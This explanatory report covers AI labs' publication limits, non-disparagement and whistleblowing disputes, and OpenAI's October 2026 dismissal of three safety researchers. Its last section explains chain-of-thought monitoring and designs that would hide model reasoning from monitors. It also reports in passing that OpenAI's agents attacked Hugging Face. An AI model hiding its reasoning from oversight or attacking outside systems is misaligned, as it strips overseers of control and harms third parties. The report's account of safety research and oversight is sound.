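Protecting trade secrets is a good explanation for much of this. In 2017, Google researchers published the Transformer, the design behind most modern language models, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. An embargo also makes sense for secrets that lose their value quickly, since six months is a long lead in AI.

Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that researchers told the *Financial Times* DeepMind had held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's. Competitive secrecy explains this less well, because a low score on a public test gives a competitor nothing to copy. The papers about OpenAI are harder to interpret, because withholding them would do nothing for Google's reputation. DeepMind might have wanted to avoid a public quarrel or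 telling attackers about a flaw before OpenAI had fixed it.

It would help to know whether DeepMind released its unflattering results along with the rest after the six months. If it did, the delay was probably about competition. Even so, a delay can protect a company's reputation, because Google may have replaced the model a paper criticises by the time the paper appears, and few people will then care. One would also have to check whether the unpublished papers contained methods that a rival could use.

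The stricter rules may have led some staff to leave DeepMind. Zeki Data, a company that tracks where researchers work, estimates that DeepMind hired about 12 research and advanced-engineering staff for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, and about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder told Nolan that this decline coincided with the tighter rules. Rivals were also making enormous pay offers during this period, and DeepMind was shifting from open-ended science to products. Several current and former employees complained about that shift. The figures do not show how many people left because they wanted to publish.

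### Brundage and Kokotajlo at OpenAI

Miles Brundage, the adviser whose team OpenAI disbanded in October 2024, resigned partly because he struggled to publish on everything important to him. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he attributes this to OpenAI's prominence and its review of publications "from so many different angles". He had helped write several versions of the company's publication rules and still thought some limits were reasonable, but they had "become too much" for him. He also wanted to be less biased, and to warn about the speed of AI progress without people dismissing his warnings as industry hype (Brundage).

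Brundage sounds credible partly because he was so moderate. He recommended OpenAI as a place to work, and Altman commented on a draft of the post. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, reports that OpenAI offered Brundage money, computing credits and early access to models for his independent work. He had not decided whether to accept, because doing so might compromise his independence.

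Brundage does not name a paper that OpenAI stopped, so it is hard to tell which motive mattered most. Concern for its reputation is plausible, and not necessarily sinister. If an OpenAI employee recommends stricter export controls on chips, journalists may report that OpenAI wants them. The company could address this with a disclaimer on the paper. If it still blocked the recommendation but allowed papers that supported its lobbying, it would be objecting to the conclusion. Five months after leaving, Brundage publicly accused OpenAI of "rewriting history" about its 2019 launch of GPT-2, as Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. OpenAI would have been very unlikely to approve that accusation as a staff publication.

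Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024, told Goldman (2024), for *Exodus at OpenAI*, that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence, and that communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI said it agreed that "rigorous debate" about AI risks was crucial, but this does not address his claims about publishing.

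Kokotajlo was a strong critic of the company, and the published interview does not identify a blocked paper either. But a chilling effect would produce few blocked papers, because a researcher who expects months of argument with the communications department may never write a first draft. The best evidence would be the projects that staff proposed and dropped, or an anonymous survey of what they had decided not to write about and why.

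### OpenAI's economists

When Brundage left, OpenAI moved his economic researchers to its new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. In 2025 *WIRED* reported that at least two researchers had resigned over the company's handling of economic research, as Windows Central recounts in *OpenAI's track record on AI safety stinks*. One of the researchers, Tom Cunningham, told colleagues in a farewell message that the team was becoming a "de facto advocacy arm for OpenAI". Anonymous sources said that the company had grown reluctant to publish findings about economic harm and preferred positive ones. In 2023, by contrast, it had published a study of which occupations were most exposed to automation.

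OpenAI disputed this. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote in a memo that he did not think the company should avoid hard subjects. He argued that OpenAI should "build solutions" as well as raise problems, because it puts AI into the world. A spokesperson said that the team studied disruption as well as benefits, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

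Kwon's principle could delay bad news if managers applied it to each paper. An economist might measure job losses among translators in two months but need two years to find a remedy, while a colleague who found that AI makes translators more productive would have no problem to solve and could publish at once. Kwon did not say that a paper must wait for a solution, so whether the principle delayed papers in this way depends on how managers used it.

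OpenAI has since published some unwelcome findings. National Review's *A More Nuanced Analysis of AI's Effect on Jobs* reports an estimate by OpenAI's economists that 18% of jobs face a high near-term risk from AI. OpenAI's *The "How" and "Why"* lists layoffs among the economists' subjects. This is good evidence that OpenAI doesn't suppress everything negative, but weaker evidence about what it did in 2025, because it had just received a lot of bad publicity for supposedly suppressing such findings.

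Cunningham's charge would be easier to test than Kokotajlo's, because the economists work with data. Someone with access could list every analysis they started and see which ones OpenAI published. If OpenAI withheld favourable and unfavourable results at the same rate, Cunningham was probably wrong. If it withheld unfavourable results to protect customers' data, it should also have withheld favourable results based on similar data.

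### How selective publication misleads outsiders

Company review can give the public the wrong idea even if every published paper is accurate. Suppose seven teams at one company measure how often its chatbot leaks personal data, each using a different reasonable method, and get 2%, 3%, 4%, 5%, 6%, 7% and 8%. The average is 5%, but if the company approves only the four lowest results, the published average is 3.5%. Outside referees could find nothing wrong with those four papers, because the bias comes from leaving out the other three, which the referees never received.

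If a competitor's chatbot leaks data 4% of the time and the competitor publishes everything, its product will look worse even though it is safer. Customers and regulators who compare the two will penalise the more honest company, which gives it a reason to publish selectively too.

Changes in wording are harder to correct for than withheld papers. A regulator who knew that the first company had withheld three papers could ask for them, but one who reads that recommendation systems can promote fairness has no reason to suspect that a draft warned of the opposite. Regulators do use this research. Reuters noted that authorities proposing rules for AI had cited studies of bias in facial analysis, the subject for which Gebru had become known.

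Outside scientists can do some of the missing research. The "Stochastic Parrots" paper relied mostly on published research, so people outside Google could have written something similar. They could not have written Carlini's account of the lawyers' edits, and they cannot study how millions of people use ChatGPT at work unless OpenAI shares the data. Bender pointed out that many leading experts on AI ethics work for large technology companies, which leaves fewer people outside to check the companies' work.

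OpenAI now brings in outside economists part-time to lead their own research, under a programme it says supports independent inquiry. The programme would help most if the economists could publish without the company's approval, apart from a check for private data and trade secrets. A company could also register a study's question and method before anyone knows the answer, and let an outside evaluator see what happened to the study. This would make it much harder to hide an inconvenient result, without requiring the company to reveal how its models work.

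## Contracts that forbid criticism: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

In April 2024, OpenAI was still asking departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing their shares. It had ended this practice by the time Miles Brundage left that October. Anthropic had non-disparagement clauses in some of its agreements until 2024. In autumn 2026, staff at Google DeepMind in London found a lifelong ban on criticism in their contracts.

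In an ordinary non-disparagement agreement, an employer dismissing someone may offer six months' extra pay in return for a promise not to criticize it in public. The employee can refuse and be no worse off than before the offer. People leaving OpenAI did not have that choice, because the company threatened to take away something they had already earned.

### How OpenAI's exit agreement worked

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, a stake in the company that they receive gradually. Once a portion has "vested", an employee normally owns it for good, much as she owns last month's salary. Kelsey Piper's second article on the subject for Vox, which the website North County Cruisers reposted, draws on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. They show how OpenAI used this equity when somebody left:

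1. The company's rules gave a leaver 60 days to sign a "general release", which normally means giving up the right to sue, or lose her vested equity.
2. The papers that OpenAI sent her also contained a lifelong ban on criticising the company and a ban on revealing that the agreement existed. In return, she could keep the equity she already had.
3. In two cases that Piper reviewed, the papers expired after seven days. When one person asked for another week to study them, OpenAI insisted on the deadline. It warned another, who had asked for two more weeks, that not signing "could impact your equity".
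4. When one leaver refused to sign and consulted a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his equity and told him instead that he would not be able to sell it.

The threat to block sales was nearly as serious as the threat to cancel the equity. OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so staff could usually sell only when the company organised a sale, known as a tender offer, and OpenAI decided who could take part. If it excluded a former employee with equity worth $2 million on paper from every sale, it could truthfully say that it had taken nothing from her, but she would usually have no way to turn the equity into cash.

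Departing employees who signed could still lose their vested equity if they later broke the ban, according to a passage from Piper's first article that Willison reproduces. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Piper that it was "egregious and unusual" for a company to threaten equity that had already vested.

The ban on criticism was in papers that staff saw only when they were leaving, so current staff could not have found it in their employment contracts.

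### Kokotajlo's refusal and Altman's apology

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign the exit agreement. The *New York Times* later reported that his equity was worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. He said publicly that refusing had cost him a lot of money and that papers he had signed on joining still limited what he could say, according to Neowin's *OpenAI reportedly threatened ex-employees of their vested equity if they criticize publicly*. But he could talk about the exit agreement because he had never agreed to keep it secret.

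Kokotajlo was probably not the first to refuse to sign. Some accounts claim that everybody before him had signed, but *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* includes former staff who say they never did. Unlike them, he told the press. Many others signed despite having criticisms. Jacob Hilton, a researcher who had left about a year earlier, wrote that he signed "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity", as The Decoder reports. Fortune (2024) cites the non-disparagement clause as a key reason why few people besides Jan Leike spoke out as OpenAI's safety staff left that spring.

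Piper's first article appeared on Friday 17 May. The next day Altman apologised in a post on X. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that the provision should not have been in any document. He added that he "did not know this was happening" and should have. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff in a message that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. He took the blame for the delay.

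Piper published the documents the following Wednesday. In April 2023, Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the company that handles OpenAI's equity. The papers included the 60-day rule and let the company, at its "sole and absolute discretion", reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero. They also let it choose who could sell their equity. Kwon had signed a letter telling a departing employee to sign the release or lose the equity. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the agreement containing the ban on criticism.

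Quartz concluded that the documents suggested Altman did know. They are strong evidence that he had the opportunity to know, but chief executives sign many papers that lawyers prepare, and his signature does not prove that he read every page. He signed the papers that set out the penalty, not the exit agreement that banned criticism, but his apology was specifically about the penalty. OpenAI did not answer when Piper asked whether his statement contradicted the documents. If Altman really was unaware, a rule that could cost his staff millions of dollars stayed in force for five years without his noticing, which suggests that the company was poor at checking itself.

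### How OpenAI released its former staff

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) reports that Altman and other executives took questions from staff on Wednesday 22 May. The next day OpenAI sent former employees a memo, which CNBC saw. According to NBC Los Angeles, OpenAI promised in the memo not to cancel vested equity "regardless of whether you executed the Agreement", so people who had refused to sign would keep their equity too. OpenAI also removed the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and released former staff from it.

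The release did not cover mutual bans, in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee, so Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) describes it as covering a majority of former staff. The exception is defensible, since somebody who negotiated a mutual promise may want to keep it. But senior people, who know the most about the company's decisions, are also the most likely to have had the bargaining power for such a deal.

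OpenAI was vaguer about the right to sell. A spokesperson said that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", and that the company didn't expect this to change. That would reassure somebody who had joined a competitor more than somebody who had criticised OpenAI. Piper wanted the company to promise explicitly that it would not exclude critics from sales.

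After receiving the release, one former employee worried that the secrecy term still prohibited acknowledging that the agreement had ever existed. That would have ruled out even saying "OpenAI has released me". The employee asked human resources for permission to disclose the old agreement and got it, but others may not have thought to ask. When *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* appeared, few people had publicly confirmed their release, so outsiders could still learn little from the silence of the rest.

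### The "right to warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after the memo, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Seven gave their names, including Kokotajlo, Hilton and William Saunders. The four who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, three of the field's best-known scientists, endorsed the letter.

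The signatories asked advanced AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity or other benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns about risks with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
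3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise such concerns publicly, provided that they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

OpenAI had largely met the first of these requests in May, at least on paper. The second would require more than a company hotline. An employee who reports to her own employer must trust it not to work out who she is, whereas an outside organisation could receive the report and pass on only its substance.

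The fourth principle is the hardest for a company to accept. Suppose an engineer believes that thieves could easily steal her company's most dangerous model. She reports the weakness, the board disagrees, and she publishes a description of it. If she is right, she may force the company to fix it, but she also shows thieves where to look. The signatories tried to limit this danger by accepting that people should not release confidential information unnecessarily and that, once a good anonymous process existed, staff should use it first. They did not settle who would decide that the process had failed.

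OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and pointed to its anonymous hotline and its board's safety committee. Google declined to comment. Neither company publicly adopted the four principles in response.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* objected that the letter's signatories called OpenAI reckless without giving many details. That is a fair complaint from readers who want to know how worried to be, and a regulator could not have opened an investigation based on the letter alone. The signatories had a partial excuse, because the May release ended their duty not to criticise the company but left their confidentiality agreements in place, and the most useful details would have been confidential. The case for a safe way to report problems also doesn't depend on any particular problem existing. But once they were free to criticise, they could have said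 more about decisions that were already public, and a couple of concrete examples would have made the letter much harder to dismiss.

### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

The ban on criticism mainly concerned what former staff could tell the public, but whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects investors in the United States, about what OpenAI's contracts let people tell the government. The *Washington Post* reported the complaint in July 2024, after Senator Chuck Grassley's office gave it the whistleblowers' letter.

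They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's permission before giving confidential information to federal authorities, with no exception for reporting violations of securities law. The agreements also allegedly made staff give up their right to the rewards that the SEC pays for such reports. They asked the agency to make OpenAI produce all its agreements containing confidentiality terms, tell staff about their rights, and pay a fine for each improper agreement.

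Requiring employees to ask for permission would defeat the purpose of a confidential report, because the company would learn who was about to make one. Employees who gave up the reward would also have to risk their careers without compensation. The SEC pays a successful whistleblower between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. A report that led to a $20 million fine would earn between $2 million and $6 million, which could make up for a lost career.

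OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected the right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process. Removing those terms does not address the allegation about permission to speak to officials, but the policy might if it took priority over the contracts. The complaint was an accusation, not a finding, and the SEC does not normally confirm whether it is investigating a company.

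### Anthropic's severance agreements

Some people had left OpenAI for Anthropic because they considered Anthropic more careful. At the end of June 2024, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote there that he was confident Anthropic had also asked at least some employees to sign secret non-disparagement agreements. A current Anthropic employee replied that he had read his contract carefully and found no such clause. Another commenter pointed out that this proved little, since OpenAI's current staff would not have found one in their contracts either.

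Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied on the forum a few days later. He said the company had routinely included non-disparagement terms in severance agreements, and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but had never linked them to vested equity. He said Anthropic had come to think the practice conflicted with its mission and had been removing the terms from its standard agreements since 1 June. He added that anyone who had signed such terms was free to say so, and that the company would not enforce them against signatories who wanted to raise concerns about safety at Anthropic.

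Anthropic's practice was much milder than OpenAI's. A departing employee who refused to sign would give up severance pay, which she had not yet earned, but keep her shares. Anthropic also began removing the terms before Habryka's accusation, though the earlier revelations about OpenAI presumably prompted the review.

McCandlish's account was not entirely accurate. He regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. Neel Nanda, a former Anthropic researcher who had signed the June letter, replied that his agreement had explicitly forbidden him to reveal its existence or terms. He added that Anthropic had since released him, and that McCandlish might not have known. At both companies, then, a senior executive publicly described the clauses more favourably than the documents justified, possibly in good faith, so the contracts are better evidence than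 executives' accounts of them.

Anthropic's promise not to enforce old clauses was also limited to safety. It would protect a former employee who said that the company had tested a model carelessly, but if she criticised its work for the military or its treatment of staff, Anthropic could argue that the promise did not apply. She would have to guess which criticisms counted as being about safety.

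Anthropic made part of the change a standing policy when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024. It promised not to impose non-disparagement obligations in a way that could discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns, and said that any non-disparagement clause it did use would leave them free to reveal that the clause existed. A written policy is better than a comment on a forum because staff can quote it and outsiders can see if the company deletes it. But Anthropic has deleted or weakened other promises in the same policy.

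### The clause in Google DeepMind's British contracts

Some British staff at Google DeepMind signed papers forbidding criticism when they joined. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who left in October 2026 over Google's military work, had signed the clause in 2024 as part of a confidentiality agreement. On 21 October he posted it on X and wrote that it "forbids any criticism forever", with no exemption for protected disclosures, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. Kirsch said he had objected to the clause in a formal protected disclosure in September and that nothing had changed.

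On the same day, the BBC broadcast its interview with Sofia Liguori, the research engineer who had resigned over the same issue. She said that in principle she could not criticise Google for the rest of her life, but she did so anyway. International Business Times UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals as Fears Grow* reports that she told the BBC staff felt watched and feared for their careers. Kirsch wrote that people were afraid to speak about AI safety and warfare because of their contracts. Google replied that it had safe channels for raising concerns and strict policies against retaliation (Paul, 2026, *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts*).

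NDTV reports that after Liguori's interview, current staff in Britain checked their contracts and some found the same lifelong ban. Dozens discussed it on an internal messaging platform, where some openly criticised the clause and others posted an emoji reading "1984". Two employees spoke anonymously to the *Washington Post*, which also reviewed a contract. One employee argued that the public often learns about the harms of AI only because someone inside a company speaks out.

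On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who had left. On 3 November a spokesperson said that Google had "recently" changed its terms for new hires to remove the part that applied after they left. The spokesperson did not give a date, so Google may have made this change before the protest. The change did not cover contracts that people had already signed, and in early November staff were still asking Google to change those too.

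The result depends on when a person joined and whether she still works there:

- A British engineer who signed the clause in 2024 and has since left is still under a lifelong ban on paper, but has Google's word that it will not enforce it.
- Her colleague who signed the same clause and still works there cannot criticise Google now. After leaving, he will have to rely on the same assurance.
- An engineer who joins on the new terms cannot criticise Google while she works there, but will be free of the ban once she leaves.

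Neither the assurance nor the new terms changed anything for current employees. Many employers would object if a current member of staff attacked them in a newspaper, but Google's current employees know the most about the models it is about to release.

Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026) sensibly notes, in the company's favour, that an employee who criticises her employer may misjudge a risk, not know the commercial background, or disagree with a decision the company was entitled to make. That justifies checking her claims, but hardly a lifelong ban on criticism.

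### The clauses compared

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the clause bound | People leaving the company who signed its exit papers | Some people who took severance pay, and some staff outside the United States | Some staff in Britain, during and after their employment |
| How long it lasted | For life | Anthropic's public statement gave no period | For life |
| What a person stood to lose | Vested equity, or the chance to sell it | Severance pay for refusing to sign | The job offer for refusing to sign; possible legal action for criticising Google later |
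| Whether it was secret | Yes | Yes, in at least one agreement | No known ban on mentioning it, but many staff had not noticed it |
| How it ended | OpenAI dropped it in May 2024 and released most former staff | Anthropic began removing it in June 2024 and promised not to enforce old clauses against safety concerns | Google dropped the lifelong part for new hires, but existing contracts still contained it in early November 2026 |

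OpenAI's ban on criticism was the harshest because it combined a large financial threat with secrecy. Google's was the easiest to discover, since staff had the text in their own files, but many looked only after a televised resignation. Most people sign a long contract when they are pleased to have a new job and are not thinking about leaving.

In each case, outsiders learned of the restrictions because someone spoke out. Kokotajlo was ready to give up most of his savings, Liguori ignored her contract, and Habryka relied on private information that he could not share. Kirsch's experience is the most discouraging for anyone who would rather resolve such disputes privately. By his account, his formal complaint in September achieved nothing, but nine days after he and Liguori went public, an executive promised not to enforce the clause.

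### Why a clause can silence people without being enforced

Altman's statement that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity may well be true, but it is weak evidence that the threat was harmless. If a hundred departing employees all sign a ban on criticism because they fear losing their shares, and all keep quiet, the company never has to cancel any equity. Its record then looks the same as that of a company that never threatened anyone.

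A former employee deciding whether to speak also has to weigh what she could lose against a benefit that would go mostly to the public. If she has $2 million in equity and thinks there is a 3% chance that the company will take it because she criticized it, her expected loss is $60,000, not counting legal fees. If an executive's assurance persuades her that the chance is only 0.5%, the expected loss falls to $10,000, but deleting the clause would remove it altogether.

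Google's staff do not appear to risk losing equity, so they have less money at stake. They would still have to contemplate a lawsuit against one of the richest companies in the world. A British court might not enforce the clause, but even a lawyer who thinks it void could not promise an employee an easy or cheap victory. One DeepMind employee told the *Washington Post* that if the clause isn't enforceable, "the reason is to basically intimidate people". *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) also quotes this remark.

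Google may have included the clause by oversight. Lawyers reuse old contracts, and a sweeping clause can survive for years because nobody thinks about it. Google has not explained why it included this one. If it was an oversight, Google should be willing to delete it, since it says it does not intend to use the power the clause gives it. Amending hundreds of contracts might reasonably take some weeks, so the delay in early November proves little. A refusal to amend them would be more telling, because an assurance from one executive might not bind the next.

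These clauses also affect which critics the public hears. A person who is furious with her employer, or rich enough not to care, may speak anyway. Someone who thinks the company generally acts responsibly but made a serious mistake with one model has less reason to take the risk. The public may then hear mainly from the angriest former employees, whom the company can dismiss as having a grudge.

### Which companies publish their whistleblowing policies

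Most large companies have a whistleblowing policy, which sets out where people can take a concern, who will investigate it and how the company will protect them. If a company publishes its policy, outsiders can judge whether, for example, a complaint about the chief executive would go to somebody who reports to him. Former employees, who can no longer read the company's internal website, can also consult it.

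OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy, the Raising Concerns Policy, in October 2024. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index found that OpenAI was the only one of the seven developers it graded that had published its full policy. The others were Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Zhipu. The institute noted that OpenAI published the policy only after the press exposed its restrictive exit agreements. Those agreements contained the worst known clause, so OpenAI's decision to publish is evidence that bad publicity can make a company more open.

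Anthropic had by then published narrower rules, in its Responsible Scaling Policy, for staff who report breaches of that policy. Google has described its channels in replies to journalists, but those replies do not let anyone check how the channels work. Kirsch used a formal process and says nothing changed. If Google had published a policy, an outsider could at least have asked whether it followed its own steps, such as replying by a deadline or sending the complaint to someone independent of the lawyers who wrote the clause.

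## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026

By autumn 2026 OpenAI had stopped asking departing staff to promise never to criticise it, but staff still had a duty to keep its secrets. At the start of October it dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which they deny. Korbak and Balesni believe OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety first.

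### Keeping a model's reasoning readable

Korbak and Balesni had worked for some time on keeping models' chains of thought readable. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Hashim (2026) explains in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that one pass through these layers is not enough for a hard problem, so the model writes down an intermediate result, reads it back and continues. Companies introduced this written reasoning, the chain of thought, to make models more capable, but it also helps with safety. If a model writes that it is about to break into a website, a person or a monitoring program can stop it.

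Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* describes an alternative in which the model sends its intermediate result back to the first layer as thousands of numbers instead of words. Researchers cannot yet read these numbers well enough to know what the model is planning.

Suppose a problem takes 600 layers of processing and a model has 100 layers, so it needs six passes. The model writes five notes before its answer if it writes after every pass, two if it writes after every second pass, and none if it makes all six passes before writing anything.

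In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper arguing that companies should keep their models' reasoning readable. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* investigation carried by Hindustan Times, reports that their co-authors included Wang and senior people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. One co-author was Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The paper asked developers to report when their models reasoned less in visible text (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*).

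In summer 2026 some staff at AI companies were discussing models that could reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal urging companies not to build such models. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel whose two dozen members included Pachocki. By August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, under which companies would agree not to pursue designs that hide the chain of thought. An agreement was needed because a company that gave up a more powerful design alone would fall behind the others. Balesni says he discussed the proposal with a board member and a senior executive. He also says he gave Greenblatt a copy without company secrets, after OpenAI had authorised him to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt.

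Greenblatt had a second connection with OpenAI. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company let METR examine some of its records and made Korbak the main technical contact. METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the logs. Korbak says he wrote to Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal chat system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt was therefore helping to investigate OpenAI with its permission while campaigning against a type of design that the company might want to use. An OpenAI employee could have had a duty to answer his questions about the logs but not to tell him how a model worked.

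Wang was best known for a different cause, "pacing", which means slowing the most advanced AI development until safety can catch up. According to the researchers' later letter, she coined the term. In July, she was one of more than a thousand staff at leading AI companies who signed an open letter calling for pacing.

### The report on Astra's design

On 1 September, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved OpenAI's forthcoming model but would make less of its reasoning visible. Greenblatt wrote that, if true, this might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Fortune (2026) describes the technique as a looped Transformer, which runs computation through the same layers more than once. Several experts told the magazine that they worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and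 taking it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all.

Pachocki called The Information's report "confused", but said he too was concerned about starting a race to build models that nobody could monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that others might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka thought the alarm was misplaced. He called the looping a "tiny architectural tweak" and pointed out that reusing layers does not by itself suppress the visible chain of thought.

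Raschka and the worried experts could both be right. In the example above, the model that goes through its layers twice still writes notes in plain English, but does more of its computation between notes. Whether that matters depends on how much looping a company adds, which companies usually keep secret.

### The leak investigation and the dismissals

Within weeks of the report, OpenAI told its staff that it was investigating the leak. In September its security team questioned several people, including Korbak, Balesni and Wang, and asked these three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the team told them it suspected Greenblatt of the leak and wanted to read their Signal messages with him. Greenblatt denies giving The Information any confidential information. The team found that some of the three had set their chats with him to delete messages automatically.

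About a week later, OpenAI called the three researchers to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which Korbak wrote that a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building.

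The *Wall Street Journal* broke the news the same day. According to Common Dreams' summary of the report, OpenAI told employees that the three had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. A company spokesperson said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said it looked as though OpenAI was firing whistleblowers, though the public had very little evidence either way at that point.

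### The open letter and OpenAI's reply

On 8 October the three researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They denied being The Information's source or dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They wrote that the Hugging Face investigation had been unprecedented and that OpenAI had made up its procedures as it went along. They said their dismissal had left former colleagues afraid and unsure what the company allowed. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they asked OpenAI to honor its promise to bring in outside auditors, keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and let its safety researchers continue talking to outside experts.

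OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October in a note that Financial Express prints in full. They said the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising concerns. They agreed that the whole industry, including OpenAI, had to commit to keeping models monitorable, and said they were finalising contracts with outside assessors. They gave no details of the breach because OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), which carries a report by the American broadcaster NPR, includes OpenAI's further claims that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

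| | What OpenAI alleges | What the researchers say |
|---|---|---|
| All three | They repeatedly broke "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and seriously breached its trust. | They never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company, and OpenAI never explained in writing what they had mishandled. |
| Korbak | He used Signal, which the company had not approved for this. That was not the only reason for dismissing him. | OpenAI told him it was because of how he communicated with METR, which was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor AI agents' thinking. |
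| Balesni | He also used Signal without approval, and that was not the only reason in his case either. | OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything and kept his managers informed. |
| Wang | She mishandled sensitive information, but the company had no problem with her access to an executive's email as such. | OpenAI told her it was because she had repeatedly accessed the executive's email. She says she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. |

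The two sides agree on more than their public statements suggest:

- OpenAI dismissed all three after an investigation that began with the leak about Astra.
- Korbak's job included working with METR.
- Korbak and Balesni used Signal to communicate with Greenblatt.
- Companies should keep their models' reasoning open to monitoring.

They disagree about these points:

- whether any of the three mishandled sensitive information;
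- whether OpenAI's rules were clear when they dealt with outsiders;
- whether their criticism had anything to do with the dismissals.

No outsider can currently check:

- what the deleted messages contained;
- what the investigators found, including the breach that the letter supposedly leaves out;
- whether other employees did the same things and kept their jobs;
- who gave The Information its story.

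Because the messages were deleted, OpenAI cannot rule out that they contained secrets, and Korbak and Balesni cannot use them to clear their names. Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, and they protect a conversation if someone later steals the phone. But they also stop an employer from checking what its staff told an outsider. A company could reasonably forbid them for work on sensitive subjects if it told its staff first.

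The investigation began with the leak to The Information, but in its note of 9 October OpenAI did not accuse the three researchers of being the source. Losing their jobs after a leak is not enough to conclude that they were the leakers. The lack of an accusation also doesn't mean the dismissals were a pretext, because investigators who look for one offence often find another.

Retaliation is plausible, since all three had pressed the company on safety and two had worked closely with outsiders. But the researchers say Balesni had support from board members and executives, which is hard to reconcile with the company being determined to silence him. Balesni has suggested a third possibility. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes him as saying that part of him wished it was "just a badly executed investigation" by people who were paranoid and short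 of sleep after a turbulent summer. This explanation fits the known facts as well as the other two.

### Jasmine Wang and the executive's inbox

OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing Wang, as she reports it, concerns her access to an executive's inbox, not an evaluator or a Signal chat. She says the company gave her the access to help with recruiting. When she no longer needed it, nearly a year before her dismissal, she asked the IT department to remove it. IT did not, and she could not remove it herself. Her phone's mail app showed the executive's messages mixed in with her own. In September she opened a sensitive one by mistake, told the executive immediately and asked IT again to end her access. She says she told nobody else what the message contained.

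OpenAI's spokeswoman told the *Journal* that the company had no problem with the access itself. If so, it must have objected to how Wang used the access or to something else, but it has not explained which.

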